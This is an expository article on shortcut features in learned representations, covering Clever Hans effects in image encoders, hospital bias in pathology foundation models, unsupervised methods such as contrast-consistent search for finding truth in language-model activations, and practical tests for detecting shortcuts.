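This is the kind of with-and-without comparison that Clevr-4 lacks, but it doesn't isolate colour. Blurring directly hides differences in sharpness and compression, so it may account for much of the improvement. Strong alterations also can't be the only way to avoid such traces, because SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, was trained without them and its features still contained less information about JPEG settings than those of some other encoders.

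### Right for the wrong reasons

Researchers must suspect that camera traces exist before they can look for them with a probe. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues instead identified which parts of two images made their representations similar, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The figures below come from this 2024 preprint. A journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, followed in 2025.

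Their method, BiLRP, starts from the dot product of two representations, $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$, which adds up the products of their entries:

$$\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x') = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

An older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides each entry among the parts of the image that produced it. It works backwards through the network and splits each neuron's value among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. BiLRP then combines the results for the two images:

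$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every part of the first image by every part of the second. Suppose an entry is 6 for one photograph of a truck, with 5 coming from a logo and 1 from the truck. For a second photograph it is 4, with 3 from a logo and 1 from the truck. The entry adds 6 × 4 = 24 to the similarity. Pairing the two logos contributes 5 × 3 = 15 of this, pairing the two trucks contributes only 1, and pairing a logo with a truck contributes the other 8.

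Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of photographs. For garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a text logo in the corner of the images, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the trucks. For fish, all three encoders responded to the people in the images rather than the fish, and CLIP responded particularly to faces.

They checked whether this mattered by training some linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and others to distinguish 16 kinds of fish. They then tested the truck classifiers with the same logo added to every image, and the fish classifiers only on photographs that contained people, with the classes rebalanced. These are the accuracies, in per cent.

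| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and barely affected the others, which fits the BiLRP result well. Removing the parts of CLIP's network that responded most to text brought its accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%. The fish results are harder to interpret because the supervised network also lost 2.0 points, so photographs with people may be harder to classify in general. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points and SimCLR 3.6, so the people probably did affect those two encoders more. Both classifiers were still right about three quarters of the time, so the encoders had clearly recorded something about the fish.

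Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the training methods rather than the data. A person in the centre of a photograph appears in most of the crops that SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match. Text and faces help CLIP match a photograph with its caption. These explanations are plausible, but CLIP was trained on captioned internet images and the other two on ImageNet, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of method and data.

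The problem can carry over to a classifier built on the encoder. Kauffmann and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two sources and used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images, to detect COVID-19. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall. It classified every X-ray from the first source correctly, but that source contained no COVID-19 cases. On the second source it was 75.2% accurate and wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients.

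BiLRP showed that text printed on the X-rays made pairs of infected patients look similar to the encoder. Infected patients would therefore be hard to separate from uninfected patients whose X-rays carried similar text. The 40% figure is imprecise because it comes from ten errors among only 25 X-rays. The data would also have encouraged a shortcut with almost any encoder, because every positive case came from the second source.

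The same study found a similar weakness in systems that detect factory defects without labelled examples. One system compared each new image pixel by pixel with its nearest neighbours among images of good products. Switching to a smoother method of shrinking the images raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, which compares the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels, also saw its F1 score fall from 0.92 to 0.85. This score combines missed defects with false alarms and is 1 at best.

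### Tissue grouped by hospital

Pathologists stain tissue before they examine it, usually in shades of pink and purple. The exact shades depend on the scanner and the laboratory's chemicals and procedures, so an encoder trained on these images could separate them by hospital instead of by disease. Of the features found in encoders in use, this is the closest to grouping photographs by colour, though it isn't based on colour alone, because hospitals also differ in how they cut the tissue and which patients they treat.

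De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such encoders on 2,000 small images of tissue, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar representations. They then calculated a *robustness index* over the whole collection:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}.$$

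If an average image has 30 neighbours with its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. Virchow2 was the only encoder to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74, although its developers had built it as an improved version of Phikon, which scored 0.84. The index includes neighbours from the same slide, which share the image's cancer type and centre and so pull every score towards 1.

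Linear classifiers identified the medical centre from the ten encoders' outputs with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. This gap is weaker evidence than the index, because some images may not have contained enough information to identify the cancer type.

The errors are a better sign of harm. De Jong and colleagues looked at the neighbours that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to choose the wrong cancer type. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same medical centre as the misclassified image, compared with the fifth expected if the centre had no influence.

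A larger benchmark, PathoROB, followed in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026). It uses a different index, which counts only two kinds of neighbour: those with the same tissue class from another hospital, and those with a different class from the same hospital. The index is the share of these neighbours that are of the first kind, so 1 is the best score and 0.5 means the two kinds are equally common. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 encoders in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those trained on more data tended to score higher.

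According to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, Kömen and colleagues also showed that one model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had supplied almost only healthy samples.

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) describes a flaw in PathoROB's index. The index considers only a fixed number of each image's nearest neighbours and excludes those that share both its tissue class and its hospital, as most of them usually do. On Camelyon, a collection of 20,400 images labelled as tumour or normal tissue, the index used fewer than half of the images for every encoder, and the images used varied between encoders.

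Their alternative gives every image a score. For each image, $d_{\text{tissue}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest images with the same tissue class from other hospitals, and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ is the average distance to the five nearest with a different class from the same hospital. The score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}.$$

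The score is positive when tissue class matters more than hospital, and negative when hospital matters more. At a score of −0.44, tissue of the same class from another hospital is about 2.6 times as far away as tissue of a different class from the same hospital.

These are the Camelyon results for four of the 20 pathology encoders and for DINOv2, which learned from ordinary images. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers.

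| Encoder | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Median score | Images scoring zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L identified tumours equally well, but almost every image had a negative score with Hibou-L. A nearest-neighbour classifier can hide this difference, because the images closest to a given image often show the same tissue class and come from the same hospital. The weakness appears only when the classifier has to rely on images from other hospitals.

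Seven of the 20 pathology encoders had negative medians on Camelyon. DINOv2, which was not trained on tissue images, had a higher median than 11 of the 20. Training on tissue images may therefore strengthen the influence of both the hospital and the disease, but the encoders differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove it.

The outcome also depends on the collection. The same 20 encoders did better on two other collections. Only one encoder had a negative median on one of these, and none did on the other, though every encoder still had negative scores for some images. Four other encoders, which represent whole slides, did worse on prostate biopsies from two centres. Three of them had negative medians when the labels were coarse, and all four did when the labels distinguished six grades. Differences between hospitals may more easily obscure finer differences between tissues, but the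 two tests used different sets of biopsies.

To measure the effect on later classifiers, Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and tissue class. Encoders with higher median scores lost less accuracy. Across the three collections, the rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 when the test images came from hospitals in the training data, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from new hospitals. This is good evidence that the grouping affects later classifiers. But the new score isn't much better than PathoROB's index at predicting which encoders will lose accuracy. Its main advantage is that it can identify individual images at risk.

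*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology encoders on eleven realistic kinds of image alteration and found them consistently more robust than older convolutional networks. Medium-sized encoders did as well as or better than larger ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that the encoders UNI-v2 and TITAN separated images more by biology than by stain or scanner.

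Even so, the best models in the tumour study lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss. The encoders had therefore captured enough information to classify the tumours, but the classifier needed examples from other laboratories to use that information reliably.

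## Unsupervised searches for truth inside language models

A few labelled slides from other laboratories corrected much of the tumour classifier's error. Researchers who study language models would like to do without labels, because they want answers to questions that people can't answer or often get wrong. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its output can be false even when its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute, contain the right answer. For example, a model trained on human writing may repeat a common misconception. If true and false statements produce different activations, an algorithm might be able to separate them without labels. But it might instead separate the statements by a more prominent property, just as k-means can sort photographs by colour.

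### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a linear probe:

1. Write each yes-or-no question $q_i$ as two texts, $x_i^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ with the answer "No". The two texts form a *contrast pair*.
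2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the probe could simply detect which answer the text contains.
4. Train the probe to turn each activation into a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

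The loss uses no labels:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises unconfident outputs. Outputting 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The final prediction is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, a probability of 0.85 for "Yes".

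The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the better accuracy. The score is therefore a clustering accuracy and can't fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models, leaving out one that had already trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed above 82% on the same model, so it was using information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

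### Splitting activations along their main direction

Burns and colleagues also tried a variant without the CCS loss. It subtracts the two activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the pairs into two groups at zero along that direction. This simple form of clustering reached 70.1% on the same tests, only 1.1 points below CCS.

They took the result as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations. It also suggests that the consistency requirement adds little, and that both methods need truth to be the feature with the largest spread. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the connection. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both average zero after step 3, so

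$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which lets a probe give confident answers. The last term increases the variance when the two texts lie on opposite sides of zero, which makes the probe's answers consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to give a low CCS loss.

Suppose truth puts the two texts of a pair at +1 and −1, while some other property puts them at +3 and −3. The differences between paired texts have a variance of 4 for truth and 36 for the other property, so the clustering variant clusters by the other property. A CCS probe with a weight of 1 has a loss of about 0.07 if it uses truth and 0.002 if it uses the other property.

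### A loss that any property can satisfy

A year after CCS appeared, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that its loss is not specific to truth. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. Then the two terms of the loss are

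$$\left[h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0 .$$

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its predictions are exactly $h$. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any division of the questions into two groups, some other probe has the same loss and produces that division.

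Like Proposition 1 on the InfoNCE loss, these theorems show that bad solutions exist, not that training finds them. The theorems also don't guarantee that a linear probe can compute the rule from a real model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged both limits and ran experiments to see what the probes learned in practice.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

They used three language models: T5-11B, a version of it tuned to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the larger Chinchilla-70B. In the first experiment, the task was to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDb collection. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, and trained probes from 50 random starting points.

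With Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, k-means and the main-direction method on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. K-means and the main-direction method separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS's results varied with the probe's starting weights, but many of its probes separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

At first sight this shouldn't happen, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, which ought to cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose one direction in the activations has these values:

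| Last word | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The "positive" texts average zero, as do the "negative" texts, so step 3 changes nothing. The difference then depends only on the last word.

In the second, more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and reported a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word attributed to her matches the answer at the end of the text, rather than represent her opinion as such.

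In a third experiment, the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify the topics of short texts from the DBpedia collection, and the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted that she would be wrong about new companies too, although they did well on other topics. K-means and the main-direction method remained accurate.

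The added features didn't always determine what the methods found. When the random words were added to DBpedia texts, k-means and the main-direction method still identified topics well with Chinchilla. The random words had less effect on the instruction-tuned model, and Alice had to state her opinion about five times before it had a clear effect. Her dislike of capitalism didn't affect that model's accuracy. We would expect this variation if the methods follow the most prominent feature, since that feature can differ between models and texts.

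### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy called cluster normalisation, which averages the two activations in each pair, clusters these averages, and then does step 3 separately within each cluster. If the clusters are "Banana" and "Shed", every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has the value +1 in the table above. Subtracting the cluster's average leaves zero, which removes the distraction. The truth signal remains because "positive" is correct for only about half of the reviews in each cluster.

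These are the accuracies on film reviews for another language model, Mistral-7B, in per cent.

| Added to the prompt | Method | Standard | With cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Main direction | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Main direction | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The remedy recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. The experiments also qualify the earlier findings. When Alice's opinion was present in the reviews, most standard CCS probes on Mistral fell to chance, but only a few of them predicted her opinion. An added feature can therefore disrupt the search for truth without being what the search finds instead. Laurito and colleagues also ran the experiment about companies on three models and could not reproduce the effect.

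Cluster normalisation can't remove a feature that takes opposite values in the two texts of a pair, because averaging the pair cancels that feature. This preserves truth, but it also preserves features such as "most people believe this". The results also still depended on the prompt's wording. On CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, telling Mistral to interpret claims literally and avoid common myths raised the main-direction method's accuracy from 66% to 79%, with or without cluster normalisation.

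Burns argued in 2022 that the features that behave like truth would be few enough for people to check each one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps predict what those people write. These sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency requirements might not exclude them.

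CCS also relies on similar numbers of true and false answers, as *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out. In the example with truth at ±1, the variance of the differences is $16r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of questions whose answer is "Yes". It falls from 4 when $r = 0.5$ to 1.44 when $r = 0.9$, and to zero when every answer is "Yes". Balancing the training set would fix this but requires knowing the answers.

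### Labels that predict one another

Later work searched for a consistent set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which scores a set of labels $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the language model predicts each label $y_i$ given all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to a maths problem both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

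The search typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score so that it can escape a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

These are the accuracies for Llama 3 models, in per cent. The reference labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdworkers' judgements for the third.

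| Task | CCS | Coherence | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Judge answers that test common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The gap between the first two columns overstates the value of coherence, because CCS trains only a small probe while the other method also fine-tunes the language model. Even so, coming within about a point of the result with correct labels is strong. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which scored an assistant's replies during further training. The assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, did as well on average as one trained with human labels.

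They argue that requiring labels to predict one another answers the objection that many features can satisfy a consistency rule, but it does so only partly. If someone labels 100 statements by political leaning, a language model can also predict each label from the other 99. The score favours labels that follow any single concept the model has learned, which may not be truth.

Wen and colleagues showed a related limit by labelling whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one. Their method did no better than guessing at these labels, and they concluded that it can't find a concept that isn't already "salient" to the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. It treats coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a set of answers, so the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description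 in the model's own terms. An arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun takes longer to describe in those terms than an ordinary idea of quality.

### Stress tests in 2026

The poem test covers a concept that the model would not use by default, so it doesn't show what happens when truth is familiar but another feature is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They paired correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems and altered one randomly chosen solution in each pair. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points when a character in the prompt agreed with the altered solution. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2.

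Other tests used texts in which the competing feature occurred naturally. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions combined many directions in the activations instead of using only the main one. That approach did not help on Civil Comments, a set of online comments, where most methods detected toxicity at least as well as the sexual content the prompt asked about.

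Tests with unbalanced data only partly supported the variance argument. When every maths solution in the training set was correct, CCS and the main-direction method did much worse than with balanced data, as the argument predicts. When every solution was incorrect, they did as well or better, which the argument can't explain.

In a more practical test, the methods had to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. The score was the chance that a safe sequence ranks above a malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. According to a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the unsupervised methods did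 poorly even with balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

These tests don't directly refute the 2025 results. Canavan and colleagues left out methods that fine-tune the model, and replaced coherence maximisation with a procedure that needs less computation and repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back into its prompt. That procedure produces labels of similar accuracy on ordinary data, so coherence maximisation probably has a similar weakness. The Llama models also date from 2024 and are well behind the leading models of 2026. Coherence maximisation came closer to correct labels with a larger model, which may mean that truth becomes more prominent as models improve.

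### How far the parallel with images goes

CCS and its clustering variant resemble k-means on a frozen encoder, such as the masked autoencoder that represented shape but grouped images by colour. In both cases the wanted feature is present, but another feature varies more. On the same kind of Mistral activations, the probe trained with labels reached 94% and CCS reached 53%.

The parallel with DeepCluster is weaker because DeepCluster uses its clusters to train the encoder, whereas CCS trains only the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. CCS can therefore fail to find the model's representation of truth, but it can't weaken that representation. Coherence maximisation is closer to DeepCluster, since each label influences later ones and fine-tuning then changes the model's weights. If the labels followed political leaning, fine-tuning could weaken the model's representation of truth,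 much as training on 20 broad groups weakened the representation of the 100 finer classes in experiments by Xue and colleagues.

Failures are also harder to notice in language models. Anyone can see that a cluster of photographs is all red, but if the questions are too hard for people to answer, nobody can tell by reading the statements whether a probe has sorted them by truth or by what some group of people believes.

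## How to test an encoder for shortcut features

Testers need measurements as well as inspection, because a cluster of red photographs that is easy to notice among two clusters is easy to miss among the 10,000 that DeepCluster makes. The easiest tests use attributes already recorded for each image. If those tests point to a shortcut, testers can confirm it with altered images.

### Compare the clusters with every recorded attribute

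A tester first runs the images through the frozen encoder, clusters the representations and compares the clusters with each recorded attribute. The attributes should include colour and object, as well as details such as camera, source and file format. Suppose there are 400 images, 100 of each type, and k-means sorts them into two clusters of 200.

| Type of image | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
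| Red cars | 95 | 5 |
| Red birds | 85 | 15 |
| Blue cars | 15 | 85 |
| Blue birds | 5 | 95 |

Cluster A holds 180 red images and 20 blue ones, and cluster B holds 20 red and 180 blue. Matching A with red and B with blue gets 360 of the 400 images right, a clustering accuracy of 90% for colour. Cluster A has 110 cars and 90 non-cars, and cluster B has 90 cars and 110 non-cars. The best match for objects pairs A with cars and B with non-cars, which gets 220 images right, or 55%.

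The clusters, the colours and the objects each divide the images in half, so each has an entropy of 1 bit, and the NMI equals the mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI}_{\text{colour}} = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53,$$

$$\mathrm{NMI}_{\text{object}} = 1 + 0.55\log_2 0.55 + 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.007.$$

The object score is close to chance. About 6% of random splits into two equal clusters would score 55% or more. The score expected by chance also depends on the number of clusters. Sorting the same images at random into 40 clusters of ten would give an average NMI of about 0.03 with the objects, over four times the value here. Testers can find the right baseline by shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation.

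The test needs more care when the attributes are correlated. If 150 of the 200 cars were red but only 50 of the 200 birds were, clusters that followed colour perfectly would score 75% for objects. The tester should look at the red images alone. If the clusters follow only colour, they won't separate the red cars from the red birds.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) uses the same method to compare collections of photographs. It clusters DINOv2's representations with k-means and scores the clusters by accuracy and NMI against the collection each image came from. It also shows that a classifier can identify the collection from differences in resolution alone, so resolution belongs on the list of attributes.

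This comparison shows which feature dominates the clusters, but it can't show that the encoder has lost information about the object. The masked autoencoder results on Clevr-4 illustrate this limit.

### Probe a trained and an untrained network

To find out what the encoder has kept, the tester trains a linear probe for each attribute, then repeats this on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from both an untrained ResNet-50 and an untrained AlexNet, so perfect accuracy on a colour probe doesn't show that training favoured colour.

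The baseline for other features can also be high. Each image in another of their collections shows a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small one with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy was about 25% with an untrained ResNet-50, and it fell in the later layers of AlexNet. The two networks in a comparison therefore need the same architecture, with probes on the same layer.

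Suppose a linear probe identifies objects with 70% accuracy from an untrained encoder's features. If accuracy is 95% after the encoder is trained, training made the object easier to read, and if it is 60%, training made it harder. Without the baseline, 60% might look like a modest success. A low score doesn't prove that the features lack information about the object, because a nonlinear classifier might recover it.

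If the tester can apply an attribute to the images, assigning it at random stops the probe from guessing it from their content. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, did this with JPEG compression settings. They also trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which they controlled how strongly the setting correlated with the class. With no correlation, a probe could barely identify the setting. A stronger correlation made it easier to identify not only the setting but also the camera's manufacturer and whether the image had been resized. A high score for one trace of the camera or image processing is therefore a reason to test for others.

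### Use images in which colour and object conflict

An ordinary test set can hide a shortcut because it has the same regularities as the training data. As Stojnić and colleagues strengthened the link between image compression and class, their networks became more accurate on test images with the same link, but a strong link made the networks less accurate on the original test images.

Conflict images break the link between an object and a shortcut feature, such as its background. The Waterbirds collection, for example, includes waterbirds on land as well as on water. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested a linear classifier trained on CLIP's representations. It correctly classified 98% of land birds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. The gap shows that the classifier relied on the background. CLIP may still have represented the birds well, because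 the classifier's training images linked the type of bird to the background.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a score for this kind of conflict. It uses pairs of images that differ in one feature and match in the other. Applied to clusters, with the object as the true label, the definition becomes

$$S_{\text{colour}} = q - 1, \qquad S_{\text{object}} = p, \qquad \text{shortcut bias} = \frac{S_{\text{object}} - S_{\text{colour}}}{2} = \frac{p + 1 - q}{2}.$$

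Here $p$ is the share of same-colour, different-object pairs that fall in the same cluster, and $q$ is the share of same-object, different-colour pairs that do. Each $S$ is the rate at which pairs share a cluster minus the rate at which they share a true label, and its subscript is the feature that differs within the pair.

In the 400 images, a red car and a red bird land in the same cluster with probability 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815, as do a blue car and a blue bird. For a red car and a blue car, or a red bird and a blue bird, the probability is 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.185. So $S_{\text{object}} = 0.815$, $S_{\text{colour}} = -0.815$ and the shortcut bias is 0.815.

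The bias is 1 if the clusters follow only colour and 0 if they follow only the object. Random clusters have a bias of 0.5, but they also meet the definition of a colour shortcut, which requires only that $S_{\text{colour}}$ be less than $S_{\text{object}}$. The baseline for comparison is therefore 0.5, not zero.

One advantage of the score is that it doesn't require matching clusters with classes. But Li, Gai and Zhang define it for problems with two classes, and it works badly with many clusters. With thousands of them, even similar images rarely share a cluster, so $p$ and $q$ are both close to zero and the score is close to 0.5 whichever feature the clusters follow. Comparing $p$ and $q$ directly works better in that case.

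Stojnić and colleagues make a similar comparison with the nearest-neighbour test for JPEG settings that Ramos and colleagues used. They run the test once with images from the correct class sharing the test image's JPEG setting and once with images from the wrong classes sharing it, then calculate the difference in accuracy.

### Change one feature at a time

When different images are compared, clusters that seem to follow colour might actually follow something else, such as brightness if the red images are also brighter. A more direct test is to change only the colour of each image, encode the new version and assign it to the nearest of the original cluster centres. The tester counts how many images change cluster, then does the same after changing only the object. Running k-means again would make the count unreliable, because the clusters could move.

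Suppose recolouring moves 80% of the 400 images to the other cluster, changing the object moves 10%, and a harmless change, such as a slightly different crop, moves 3%. The clusters then depend mostly on colour and slightly on the object.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a version of this test for classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they trained a network on X-rays of hands in which a hospital tag marked every child who had not reached puberty. They then added the tag to X-rays that the network had put in other age groups, and measured the share that the network moved to the pre-puberty group. They treated a network as relying on the tag if this share was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the share was below 0.1. Counting only moves into one group is stricter than counting all changes. For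 the cars and birds, the equivalent is the share of blue images that move to the mostly red cluster when recoloured red.

This is the strongest evidence that colour itself affects the clusters, provided the edit changes nothing else. Such edits are easy to make in computer-rendered scenes but hard in photographs, where replacing a car with a bird also changes the outline, the shadows and the visible background. A recoloured photograph may also look so unnatural that the encoder responds to that instead of the new colour. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because we can't measure changes in colour and changes in object on a common scale.

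### Why loss and stability are not enough

None of these tests uses the training loss, because a low loss doesn't show that an encoder has learned to represent objects. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proves that an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss while suppressing information about the object. Similarly, if DeepCluster's pseudo-labels follow colour, an encoder that records only colour can predict all of them.

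Even when the training labels are correct, the loss may not show whether a network relies on a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang trained networks to classify red and green digits as small or large, with colour matching the answer 90% of the time. One network learned from all the images at once and another from batches of 128. Both reached a training loss of zero. Judging by the gradients from individual images, the first still separated images mainly by colour and the second mainly by digit. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely reflected this difference, at 97.1% for the first network and 98.1% for the second.

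Stable clusters aren't a reliable sign that an encoder groups images by object, either. If DeepCluster split the cars and birds by colour in every round, the NMI between successive rounds would be 1, but the NMI between clusters and object labels would be 0. In Caron and colleagues' experiments, the encoder learned useful features even though the NMI between rounds stayed below 0.8.

Caron and colleagues chose DeepCluster's settings, including its 10,000 clusters, by accuracy at classifying objects in the labelled validation images of Pascal VOC, rather than by loss or stability. Model selection was therefore supervised. The labels never entered the training loss, but the researchers could use them to rule out settings that produced poor object features. Someone with a collection of unlabelled medical scans can't make the same check, so DeepCluster's published results may overstate how well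 it would work on those scans.

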